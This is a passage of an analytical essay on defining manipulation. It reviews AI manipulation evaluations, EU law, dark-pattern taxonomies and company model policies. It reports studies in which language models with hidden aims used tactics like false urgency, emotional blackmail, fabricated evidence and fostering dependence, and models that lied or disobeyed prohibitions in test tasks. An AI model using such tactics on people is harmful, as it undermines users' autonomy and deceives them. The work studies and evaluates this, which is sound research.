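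The researchers saw this pattern in five environments, then added Inbox Triage to test it. They classed it as commissive and pre-registered their predictions before running any models. They predicted mainly that framing would have at least twice the effect of difficulty, and it had about six times the effect (0.104 against 0.017). They also correctly predicted that framing would matter most and that merely describing an incentive would have little effect. This is much better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, although Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly responded to anything in this task, so the result rests on the other four models.

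The explanation is less well supported than the prediction. In Sales, a model with a flawless product has no defects to hide, so worse products almost inevitably lead to more misleading answers. In Debate, difficulty is how far the jurors start from the false side, and the score is how often they move towards it, so an effect of difficulty may reflect the jurors rather than the debater. It is also odd to class Bargaining as commissive, since "I value these tokens at 80" looks like an assertion.

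The statistics also leave some doubt. Difficulty had the largest effect in 17 of the 18 pairings of a model with an assertive task, and in none of the 18 pairings with a commissive task. But the six results from each task aren't independent of one another. When the researchers allowed for this, the gap between the two groups had a p-value of 0.106, so a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if the two kinds of task didn't differ.

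Some tendencies did carry over between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the six models that doesn't reason before it answers, kept lying in Bargaining even when the penalty made lying a losing move. It kept back 42 percent of its tokens in Village Commons under the strictest framing, and it buried about a fifth of the target emails in Inbox Triage despite an explicit instruction never to let the topic matter. Yet it lied less often overall in Bargaining than any other model. Its disregard for penalties and prohibitions seems to be stable, but that isn't the same as being manipulative, so "manipulation" may have been the wrong trait to look for.

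Zaman and colleagues also note that they used one wording for each condition, though rewording the framing in two of the tasks changed little, and that they didn't measure whether the models could tell they were being tested. It is unclear exactly which models they tested, because the identifiers they list for "GPT-5.5" and "DeepSeek V4 Pro" are those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

### What ordinary people would call manipulative

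In the couples study and the study of models, the researchers decided what counted as manipulation. Sets of stories like those about the beggar in the chocolate shop could show how other people use the word.

Suppose a man wants to borrow his sister's car. In one version he asks. In another he lies that the buses aren't running, in a third he sulks until she agrees, and in a fourth he lies and sulks. If most people said he manipulated her in each of the last three versions, that would fit both Rudinow's definition and a cluster account with a low threshold. If few people said so about the lie or the sulking alone, but most did when he combined them, that would count against Rudinow's definition, because on his view the lie is enough. A cluster account could easily explain that result.

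Jongepier and Klenk suggest that such surveys would be especially doubtful evidence if manipulation were a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. That is a good reason not to let a survey decide what a law should prohibit, but it is a weaker objection here because Noggle's puzzle is about an ordinary word.

A more practical problem is that averages can mislead. Suppose half the participants think that only lies are manipulative and the other half think that only sulking is. Then 50 percent will call the lie manipulative, 50 percent the sulking and 100 percent the combination. These averages would suggest that people's concept of manipulation is "lying or sulking", even though no participant has that concept. To detect this, the researchers would have to ask each participant about all four versions.

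## Lists of manipulative techniques in AI safety evaluations

Researchers who test language models for manipulation need something to look for in a transcript, even if the word has no settled definition. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll and colleagues found that notions of manipulation by AI systems depended on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, all of which were difficult to build into a definition. Several research groups have since worked around this by writing a general definition and then counting techniques from a list.

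### What evaluators define and what they count

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". It cites three different accounts of manipulation in support. Noggle thinks manipulators induce mistakes, Klenk thinks they are careless about reasons, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think they hide their influence.

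Circumvented reasoning isn't visible in a transcript, so Akbulut and colleagues count eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of outsiders, making people doubt their sources of information, making them doubt their own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

The cues come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), in which El-Sayed and colleagues mapped the mechanisms by which generative AI persuades people. They focused on harm from the process of persuasion and considered how developers might reduce it, such as by training classifiers to detect manipulation. For the 2026 evaluation, DeepMind's researchers consulted outside experts and kept the eight cues that seemed most important for tracking threats to people's ability to decide for themselves, so the list covers less than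 the definition does.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses people's deliberation and serves the manipulator's goals. It scores conversations on 15 strategies. Six work on information (fabricating evidence or faking authority, for example), five work on emotions (flattery, emotional blackmail), and four involve hidden plans (bluffing, pretending to be neutral). A language model judge gives each strategy 0 to 10 points and adds them up, for a maximum of 150.

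In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) present PUPPET, a framework that identifies manipulation by three features, hiddenness, exploiting vulnerabilities and targeting the individual. They state that an action can be manipulation without having all three. This makes PUPPET a cluster account, though hiddenness seems to matter most, because they write that manipulation critically involves pursuing an undisclosed aim. They list 17 tactics for exploiting vulnerabilities, including shame, flattery, defaults and appeals to authority. Like Noggle, they ask separately whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong. A chatbot that secretly steers someone towards better sleep could therefore be manipulating him for his own good.

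The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". This account is unified, with no list of tactics, but it is narrow. It excludes most nagging, for example, because people are usually well aware of being nagged. Another passage uses the wording "awareness or consent", which might cover some kinds of pressure that the first definition leaves out.

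| Source | Manipulation is | What the researchers count | Type of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Circumventing people's capacity to reason | Responses with at least one of eight cues | Mixed: unified definition, disjunctive measure |
| Yue and colleagues | Covert influence that interferes with deliberation | The sum of 15 scores | Mixed: unified definition, added-up list |
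| Shen and colleagues | Some combination of three features | Changes in belief after a model uses listed tactics | Cluster |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Influence without full awareness or understanding | Changes in belief or behaviour in many experiments | Unified |

A mixed account can be inconsistent when an item on its list covers something that its definition doesn't. DeepMind's cue for fear requires the model to exaggerate or invent a danger, but its cue for guilt requires only that the model make someone feel he has done wrong or is about to. Suppose a user plans to move out without notice, and the model truthfully tells him that his flatmates won't be able to pay the rent. The model has appealed to guilt, but it has also given him a good reason to change his plan.

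Similarly, a model satisfies the cue about sources by questioning the validity of what other people or the news media have told the user, as a good adviser does when someone relies on a bad source. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which the model only had to help a simulated person decide. The model used cues in 1.9 percent of its responses, and doubt about sources was more prominent among those cues than when the model was arguing for a side. Some of this doubt may have been ordinary caution.

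PUPPET's example of gaslighting is the question "Are you sure that's really what you want?" People also ask their friends this out of concern, so Noggle's point that the same technique can be innocent on another occasion applies here.

### Cues and changes of mind

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations the researchers also told the model to use manipulative cues, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone.

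They counted cues only in the conversations about policy. When they asked the model for cues, 30.3 percent of its responses contained at least one, compared with 8.8 percent when they didn't. But the extra cues made little difference to people's opinions. Among participants who started on the opposite side, 31 percent switched after reading the cards, 46 percent after talking to the model without instructions to use cues, and 49 percent after talking to the model with those instructions. The difference between 46 and 49 percent could easily be due to chance.

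The results also varied a lot by subject. The model strengthened people's views about investments much more than the cards did. On supplements, the model did worse than the cards when it wasn't told to manipulate, perhaps because the researchers presented those cards as focus group reviews, which people may find convincing.

Outcomes varied by cue. People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on their sources or maligned a group. These associations don't show that guilt trips backfire, because the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

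PUPPET produced a similar mismatch. In it, 1,035 people each discussed an everyday problem with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and their agreement with a related statement moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Detection of manipulative tactics had almost no correlation with how far a person's belief moved (between −0.02 and 0.04). A general rating of persuasiveness correlated slightly better, at 0.14. Language models that tried to predict the change reached 0.38 to 0.46, but they were also given each person's starting score, which helps a great deal because someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up.

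The lists may still pick out the right techniques, since a guilt trip that fails is still attempted manipulation. But an honest argument can also change someone's mind, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the same difficulty. Its table of estimates of how well models manipulate includes an experiment in which 2,190 people became less convinced of conspiracy theories after discussing them with an AI. In the published example, the AI explains correctly that steel loses strength long before it melts. The table's notes describe this experiment as arguably beneficial persuasion, and it does not seem to fit the report's definition of manipulation.

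The Mistake Account suggests it would be better to measure whether people end up with false beliefs or with choices they themselves think are poor. Shen and colleagues come closer to measuring this than the others. Half of the secret aims they gave the model were harmful, such as making users dependent on it. People were about twice as likely to move towards the harmful belief when the model had such an aim.

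### What a list makes possible

The main advantage of counting techniques separately is that people who disagree about what manipulation is can still use the results. Suppose a model often invents deadlines. Noggle would call this manipulation because it induces a mistake, and Gibert would say the model infringes the user's right not to be misled. Barnhill would want to know about it whatever we call it. A philosopher who thinks that deserved guilt is never manipulative can ignore the figures for guilt and keep the rest. None of them could pick out the figures they need if the researchers had published only the share of responses that were "manipulative".

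Separate scores also show changes that a total would hide. Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 additional goals, such as steering users towards a particular option or increasing their dependence on the model. Its average score rose by 0.70 for encouraging dependence and by 0.36 for emotional blackmail, but fell by 0.47 for fabrication. An auditor who measured only fabrication would have concluded that the additional goals made the model safer.

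They also tried instructing the model to be objective and respect users' autonomy. Scores for dependence fell by 1.41 and for emotional blackmail by 1.03, while those for vagueness and feigned neutrality rose. A developer could reasonably keep this instruction and work on the vagueness separately. GPT-5.4's main scores hardly changed under either kind of instruction, so what helps one model may not help another.

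Naming techniques might help users too. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels PUPPET's 17 tactics during a conversation. In early interviews, one person who had sensed the model was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" said the labels helped with this. But a panel listing every tactic overwhelmed people, who found it easier to think about three broad kinds of pressure (emotional, cognitive and social). In the main experiment, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful secret aim. Those who had the interface moved 78 percent less towards that aim than those who didn't.

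This is a large effect, but we can't tell how much of it came from naming the tactics, because the interface also revealed the model's hidden aim and the experiment compared the whole interface with no interface. Perhaps a one-sentence warning that the chatbot had a secret aim would have worked just as well. If that warning worked equally well against flattery, false scarcity and guilt trips, it would be only weak evidence for a unified account, because people who distrust an adviser tend to discount everything it says, including its good arguments. Researchers could check this by giving the same warning about a model that argues honestly.

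### Techniques that aren't on the list

DeepMind's definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information, but none of its eight cues covers a plain false statement. A model that made up a study to promote a supplement, without frightening or rushing anyone, could score zero. Flattery isn't on the list either, although flattering users to win their trust was one of the three most common strategies in *CogManip*.

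This makes it harder to tell why people changed their minds in conversations with few cues. The model may have given them good arguments, or it may have used techniques that nobody was counting. A low cue rate is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't manipulate people. A high rate is better evidence that it does, provided that not too many of the cues are truthful warnings or sensible doubts.

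A longer list helps only with techniques that someone has already named. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge might miss novel tactics. Training could make this problem worse. Two of their 15 strategies never appeared in 13,000 conversations. One was flatly denying facts the user had described, and the other was insisting on an error after the user had pointed it out. Yue and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models out of blatant gaslighting, and that models now use subtler kinds. If so, training a model against a list may partly teach it to manipulate people in other ways.

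The short conversations could also explain the missing strategies. Each lasted only four turns, and a model can't insist on an error until the user has noticed one. Longer conversations with better-informed users would be a fairer test.

With little extra work, evaluators could also look for techniques missing from the list. After checking a response for each listed technique, a judge could say whether it undermined the person's reasoning in some other way. The evaluators could read the responses that got a "yes" and add any new technique to the next version of the list. Akbulut and colleagues already have a general definition they could use for this.

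Judges may not find it harder to agree on how manipulative a conversation is than on which tactics it contains. Two trained annotators labelled a sample of PUPPET's conversations, and Shen and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.47 on which tactic the model was using, 0.61 on how manipulative a conversation was, and 0.80 on how strongly the model was pursuing a hidden aim. The annotators rated only 17 whole conversations, so these differences may not hold up, but they count against the common assumption that people who disagree about manipulation will at least agree about guilt trips and flattery.

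DeepMind's results also suggest that disagreement over what counts as manipulation has partly become disagreement over the individual cues. Its automated judge was correct on about 95 percent of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57 percent of a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts agreed with the automated judge slightly more often than chance would predict, and agreed with laypeople no more often than chance.

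### Counting the same thing twice

Yue and colleagues tell their judge that one sentence may contain several strategies, and that it should identify as many as possible. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely user that nobody understands him as well as it does, so he should decide tonight before he loses his nerve. The judge could give this 4 points for flattery, 4 for encouraging dependence and 4 for false urgency, for a total of 12. This is more than a model can get for fabricating evidence in the most damaging way.

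Counting one act under several labels isn't always a mistake. The chatbot both flattered and hurried the user, and either might have affected him without the other. Pluralists expect a single act to be wrong in several ways. But the total is misleading when two labels describe the same feature. *CogManip*'s strategies include appearing to share the user's goals while hiding different intentions, and pretending to be neutral while hiding a preferred conclusion. A model with a secret goal will often do both at once.

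*CogManip* gives every model a secret goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and instructs it never to mention the goal. A model can therefore score on both strategies just by following its instructions. These were two of the three strategies that averaged more than 3 points, so they account for a good part of the totals.

The totals correlate at −0.89 with how well the user resisted, which is the strongest evidence that they measure something important. But the user was another language model, and its instructions gave it a 30 to 60 percent chance of wavering whenever the evaluated model targeted its weaknesses. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. We would expect a strong correlation from this design even if the strategies had no effect on real people. Feigned neutrality was associated with more resistance, but its points still count towards the total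 like any others.

A given total is also hard to interpret. Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 points. A conversation could reach 30 if the judge found slight signs of all 15 strategies, at 2 points each, or if it gave three strategies 10 points each, a score it is supposed to reserve for behaviour that completely deprives the user of autonomy. Most people would consider the second conversation far worse. Human annotators also used the scale inconsistently, and some gave totals as high as 120. After the researchers adjusted for each annotator's habits, the human totals correlated with the automated judge's at 0.46.

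### Two models with the same average

Averages have a similar problem even if every individual result is accurate. Suppose evaluators run the same number of tests in each of five categories, namely false urgency, flattery, guilt, false authority and gaslighting. Model A manipulates in 50 percent of the tests for false urgency and never in the others. Model B manipulates in 10 percent of the tests in every category. Their averages are the same:

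A: (50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 10%

B: (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 10%

Model A's developer has one serious fault to correct and knows where it is, while model B's developer has to deal with a mild tendency that appears everywhere, and may need to change how the model pursues goals in general. A company choosing between the models would want to know which situations its customers are likely to be in.

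Now suppose the evaluators decide that false urgency is really two techniques, false deadlines and false scarcity. They test each separately, and A manipulates in 50 percent of the tests for both. B still manipulates in 10 percent of the tests in every category:

A: (50 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 16.7%

B: (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 6 = 10%

A now looks much worse than B, although neither model has changed. If the evaluators had instead divided gaslighting, which A never uses, A's average would have fallen to 50 / 6 = 8.3 percent and B would have looked worse. They could produce either ranking by choosing which category to divide. Adding up the scores wouldn't solve this problem, because dividing false urgency in two raises A's total from 50 to 100 and B's from 50 to 60.

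The average is a formative measure, so its meaning depends on which items make it up. Evaluators can make that meaning clear by weighting each category by how often it comes up in use. Suppose 80 percent of a shopping assistant's relevant conversations offer an opportunity for false urgency. Model A would then manipulate in 0.8 × 50 = 40 percent of them, and B in 10 percent. Splitting false urgency into two categories would no longer affect the result, because the two would share the 80 percent. This weighting still treats a false deadline as no worse than empty flattery, so evaluators might also weight the categories by how much harm they do. They would have to defend those weights, but that is better than letting the weights depend on how someone happened to divide the list.

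DeepMind's measure avoids this problem because Akbulut and colleagues count a response once, whether it contains one of the eight cues or several. If evaluators checked every conversation for all five techniques and counted conversations the same way, and A used false urgency in half of its conversations, A would score 50 percent no matter how finely they divided false urgency.

B's score would depend on how often its techniques occurred together. It would be 10 percent if B always used all five in the same conversations, 50 percent if it never used two together, and about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) if the techniques occurred independently. The drawback is that one mild cue counts as much as five severe ones. Adding a cue to the list can raise the score but never lower it, so rates from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

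Akbulut and colleagues reject "uninterpretable singular numerical scores" and report each cue separately alongside the overall rate. This seems right, because the separate figures would have shown that A's behaviour was the same before and after the evaluators changed the list.

### When the remedies conflict

In the post from Cardiff University, Klenk calls this way of characterising manipulation the "laundry list" approach. He objects on practical grounds that openness about an influence may conflict with preventing harm, and that a long list of features that merely indicate manipulation is too complicated to yield consistent requirements for designers.

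Suppose a man who has told a chatbot about his gambling problem asks it to plan a weekend in a city with a famous casino. The chatbot could leave the casino out without saying so, which may protect him but hides an influence on his plans. Or it could tell him why it left the casino out, which is open but might start him thinking about it. If the evaluation designer's list includes both hidden influence and harm, she will find something wrong with either answer.

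A pluralist would reply that the list has exposed a real conflict. The man has an interest both in knowing how the chatbot is influencing him and in staying away from the casino, and the designer has to decide which matters more here. Klenk's own criterion would favour the explanation, because it reveals the man's reasons to him. But if explanations like this often sent people to the casino, she would still have to ask whether the chatbot should give them.

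The objection is stronger when a badly worded item creates the conflict. Suppose a user says he is going to drive home after several drinks. If the chatbot tells him that he could kill someone, it makes him feel that he is about to do something wrong, which DeepMind's definition counts as an appeal to guilt. If it says nothing, it withholds something he needs to hear. The chatbot should obviously warn him, so the designer has no difficult choice to make. DeepMind's general definition helps to locate the error, since a truthful warning gives the driver something to reason about and doesn't circumvent his reasoning. The evaluators could correct the cue by requiring the guilt to be undeserved or excessive, just as the cue for fear requires the danger to be exaggerated or invented.

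## Lists and general rules in law and company policy

Evaluators can correct a badly worded cue in the next version of their test, but regulators and courts must apply a rule as written, often to companies that designed their products with the rule in mind. The main European laws and the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic all combine named techniques with general wording, in different proportions.

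### The prohibitions in the AI Act

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Point (a) of its first paragraph covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Any one of these kinds of technique will do, but using one isn't enough to break the law. The German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, describes the conditions as cumulative, so a practice has to meet all of them:

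prohibited ↔ (subliminal or manipulative or deceptive) and distorted behaviour and significant harm

Behaviour counts as distorted if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The harm can fall on them or on someone else, and need only be reasonably likely.

Point (b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't mention informed decisions. Together the two points resemble Rudinow's two alternatives, deception and playing on a weakness, but Rudinow counted any weakness. Suppose a company used AI to aim its sales pitch at recently bereaved parents. Bereavement isn't a disability or a matter of age, and it would be hard to classify as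 a social or economic situation. A regulator would probably have to use point (a) and argue that the technique was manipulative.

The Commission first proposed that point (a) ban only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques to amendments from the European Parliament. The longer list is useful to a court, even though much deception is already manipulation on most philosophical accounts. Noggle's Mistake Account counts the grumpy man's "No clue!" as manipulation and Cohen's account doesn't, but a judge faced with a lying chatbot can call the lie deceptive and move on to the other conditions without deciding whether it is also manipulation.

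Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, published in July 2026, extended Article 5 again by adding two prohibitions that apply from 2 December. They concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The amendment did not change points (a) and (b), so the law still does not define "manipulative".

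### How the Commission explains "manipulative"

Regulators can look for guidance in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025 and don't bind the courts. The guidelines' example of a subliminal technique, cited by the European Audiovisual Observatory, is text or images that flash up during a video too quickly for viewers to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those designed to influence or control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice, or that objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or features of the situation.

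This is a unified account with some typical features added. An engineer could check a video for single-frame images without any theory, but to check whether a chatbot undermines free choice, she would need a view about what free choice requires. Noggle, Klenk and Cohen have different views about that. The guidelines' examples help with similar cases, such as a system that uses someone's personal data to write messages that exploit his weaknesses.

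The word "purposefully" is also difficult because it seems to require someone with a purpose, yet the law covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The Commission resolves this by looking at what the technique does, and the Future of Privacy Forum likewise concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because people rate those techniques highly during training. On this reading, the travel website whose software selected a pale grey link for declining insurance could be using a purposefully manipulative technique, although its designer only wanted more sales.

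The ban's coverage of pressure is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum describes point (a) as aimed at AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing, which would leave out nagging. But Recital 29, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, extends to techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The condition about informed decisions counts against covering pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging may know everything relevant, as Ruth did when she gave in to her son on Tuesday evening. If a shopping chatbot had worn her down in the same way, a court would have to decide whether a decision can fail to be "informed" because the person was too tired to act on what she knew.

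In most everyday cases, where the tactics are minor, the harm condition would settle the matter before the court had to decide what "manipulative" means. A customer who buys a £20 insurance policy by accident has lost £20, and even if thousands of others have done the same, it is doubtful that any of them has suffered significant harm. The website could still break the rule, because the guidelines allow for harm that builds up over time or across many people. *Recital 29* adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, aren't in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other law. Whether they comply is largely a question of consumer law.

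### A blacklist with a general clause

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, governs how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. It has three layers. The first is an annex of practices that are always unfair, originally 31 of them. The second prohibits misleading practices and aggressive ones, meaning those that use harassment, coercion or undue influence. The third is a general clause prohibiting any practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive defines this distortion in almost the same words that the AI Act later used, but unlike the Act, it does not require significant harm.

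The middle layer is close to the philosophers' division between trickery and pressure, except that it also includes coercion. The blacklist includes both trickery and pressure too, and its items are specific. A trader may not falsely claim that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision, keep making unwanted sales calls, or guilt-trip a consumer by telling her that his job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless she buys. His advertisements may not directly urge children to persuade their parents to buy something. Legislators could ban such advertisements without deciding whether a child who nags her parents is manipulating them.

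If a practice is on the blacklist, nobody has to show that it affected anyone's decision. When a shop advertises a false midnight deadline, a regulator needs only the advertisement and proof that the offer continued afterwards. But a listed practice counts as unfair even when it does no harm. A struggling bookshop that truthfully tells a customer it will close unless she buys more books may break the rule about livelihoods, even though the customer might well want to know.

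Suppose a company's companion chatbot tells a user who tries to cancel his subscription that it will be lonely without him. The message is much like the plea about the trader's livelihood, but the blacklist doesn't cover it because a chatbot has no livelihood. The regulator can argue that the message is misleading, if users are likely to believe that the chatbot has feelings it lacks. Or she can argue that it is aggressive, for which she has to show that the company used a position of power to apply pressure and significantly impaired users' freedom of choice. If both arguments fail, she can still use the general clause, but she would need evidence that users who would otherwise have cancelled kept paying because of the message, and an argument that an honest business wouldn't send it.

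Each step beyond the blacklist takes more evidence and argument, but the company can't escape liability merely because its tactic is new. If several regulators reach the same decision, legislators can add the tactic to the blacklist, as they did in 2019 with fake consumer reviews. National governments can't add items of their own. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Belgium's general ban on combined offers, because combined offers weren't on the directive's list and so had to be judged case by case.

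The general clause still faces the philosophical problem, even though it avoids the word "manipulative". Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, measured against honest market practice and good faith, so whether shops may show customers the expensive suits before the sweaters depends on what we think honest shops do. Mandava and Millum's definition had a similar gap, which they filled with the word "illegitimately".

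The Italian lender Compass Banca offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority considered this aggressive, partly because the presentation could make customers think they had to buy both. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but it held that offering the products together isn't always aggressive or unfair, so national courts have to look at the details of each case. The general clause can therefore cover the exploitation of biases, but no one can tell from it in advance which framing goes too far.

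### Dark patterns

Dark patterns have been similarly hard to define. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) compared researchers' definitions and found neither a consistent definition nor a single concern behind them. Some definitions focus on features of the interface, such as whether it is deceptive. Others focus on how it affects users, what the designer intended, or who gains and who loses. Mathur and colleagues conclude that the research reflects a set of related considerations, which makes "dark pattern" look like a cluster concept.

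They recommend that researchers name the value they think a design damages, such as users' welfare, users' autonomy or competition between firms, and then measure the damage. They don't propose a better definition. Barnhill gives similar advice about manipulation. For the pale grey link, one researcher might measure how much money customers waste and another how many understood that they could decline. The same design could do badly on one measure and well on the other.

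Lists have still continued to grow. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) combined ten taxonomies from researchers and regulators, including one that Mathur had helped to write, into a three-level ontology of 64 types. The top level contains five broad strategies: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. The middle level contains more specific approaches, and the bottom level contains particular designs. For example, a countdown timer is a way of creating urgency, which is a kind of social engineering.

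These levels help a list cover new cases. If a chatbot tells a customer that it can hold a price only until the end of the conversation, that fits under creating urgency and needs no new category. The levels also help reduce the double counting found in evaluation lists, since an investigator can report one case of urgency whether she found a timer or two differently worded warnings. But where a type belongs is partly a matter of choice. Gray's 2018 taxonomy made nagging a top-level strategy, while the 2024 ontology places it under forced action. The difference should matter to a regulator who counts violations by strategy, though a designer whose product keeps asking users to turn on notifications probably won't care.

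### Two company documents

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use these documents in training. OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance rests on five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

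Manipulation appears in the Model Spec's "red-line principles". In the 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate or exclude people, whether by targeting them or on a large scale, to undermine their autonomy, or to weaken their part in civic life. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the one published a year later and found the red lines unchanged. The principle doesn't define manipulation, and since it lists undermining autonomy separately, it leaves open whether all manipulation undermines autonomy. A more specific rule in the 2025 version prohibited the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and gave psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering.

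The new version is more useful on well-meant influence. Mowshowitz quotes a passage saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of his regret as his decision. Even with a kind motive, the chatbot planning a weekend for a man with a gambling problem would be doing what the passage warns against if it silently left out the casino because it had decided what he really wanted.

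Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as trying to change what people think or do by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Elsewhere it lists false urgency, exploiting emotions, threats and dishonest persuasion as ways of manipulating users against their own interests, which Claude shouldn't do even if the business deploying it asks. The list is broader than the definition because it includes threats. A threat usually works because the target reasons correctly about it, so it is hard to see how it bypasses her rational agency. The list is also narrower, since it covers only manipulation against users' interests.

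Askell and colleagues also list what Claude may do to change people's minds. It can share evidence, give demonstrations, offer good arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A list of permitted methods already excludes any newly discovered way of exploiting a bias, whereas a blacklist permits it until somebody updates the list. Requiring accuracy also handles the drunk driver case better than a ban on appeals to guilt would, because his guilt is appropriate and the danger is real.

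But a list of permitted methods, read strictly, excludes too much. A warm tone may encourage a nervous user to see a doctor, but it is neither evidence nor argument, and Cohen's point about tone of voice was that nearly all speech has some such influence. The constitution isn't that strict in practice. In one of its examples, a man whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether he could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't tell him that nothing could have helped, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that his grief shows how much he cared. The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis, so Claude has to choose what to emphasise without misleading him, and no list could specify how to do that.

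Much therefore depends on "illegitimate", which the constitution leaves to judgement. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. That would help with some terms, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would give little help in deciding whether a chatbot may sincerely praise a user to get them to finish a tax return.

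| Rule | General wording | Named techniques | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, points (a) and (b) | Manipulative techniques, undefined in the law | Subliminal and deceptive techniques, exploiting three kinds of vulnerability | Distorted behaviour and significant harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Lack of professional diligence | A blacklist, plus misleading and aggressive practices | Distorted decisions, except for the blacklist |
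| OpenAI's Model Spec | Respect for human agency | A few ways of steering users, in the 2025 version | None in the red line on manipulation |
| *Claude's Constitution* | Illegitimate means that bypass rational agency | Four forbidden tactics and several permitted methods | Against users' interests, for the four tactics |

### What is left for the general clause

Blacklists usually contain tactics that people already agree about, and the disputed ones are left to the general clause. Combining the two therefore doesn't remove the hard cases, though it can make them rarer. A regulator who handles eighty of a hundred complaints with the blacklist has more time for the other twenty. Companies also have less reason to make small changes to a banned tactic when a general clause will cover the new version.

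How well the clause handles the remaining cases depends on what must be proved. The directive's clause requires a changed decision, which a company's own A/B tests may reveal, and a judgement about honest practice. Under the AI Act, a regulator must establish that a technique was manipulative or deceptive and also prove harm. The size of the fines is a reason for this caution, but the law ends up combining the vagueness of a general clause with a high burden of proof. Lawmakers adopting Sunstein's proposed right, which needs only an approximate definition, would also have to decide what else to require.

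Companies can use vaguer wording when training models, because models aren't fined for misreading it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer judgement because rules fail in unforeseen situations. They add that training a model on even a narrow rule can affect its character broadly. A model trained only to avoid eight named cues might treat anything else as acceptable, or avoid upsetting people even when they are about to drive drunk. Training it on the reasons for avoiding those cues might prevent both errors, but only if the reasons are clear enough to apply.

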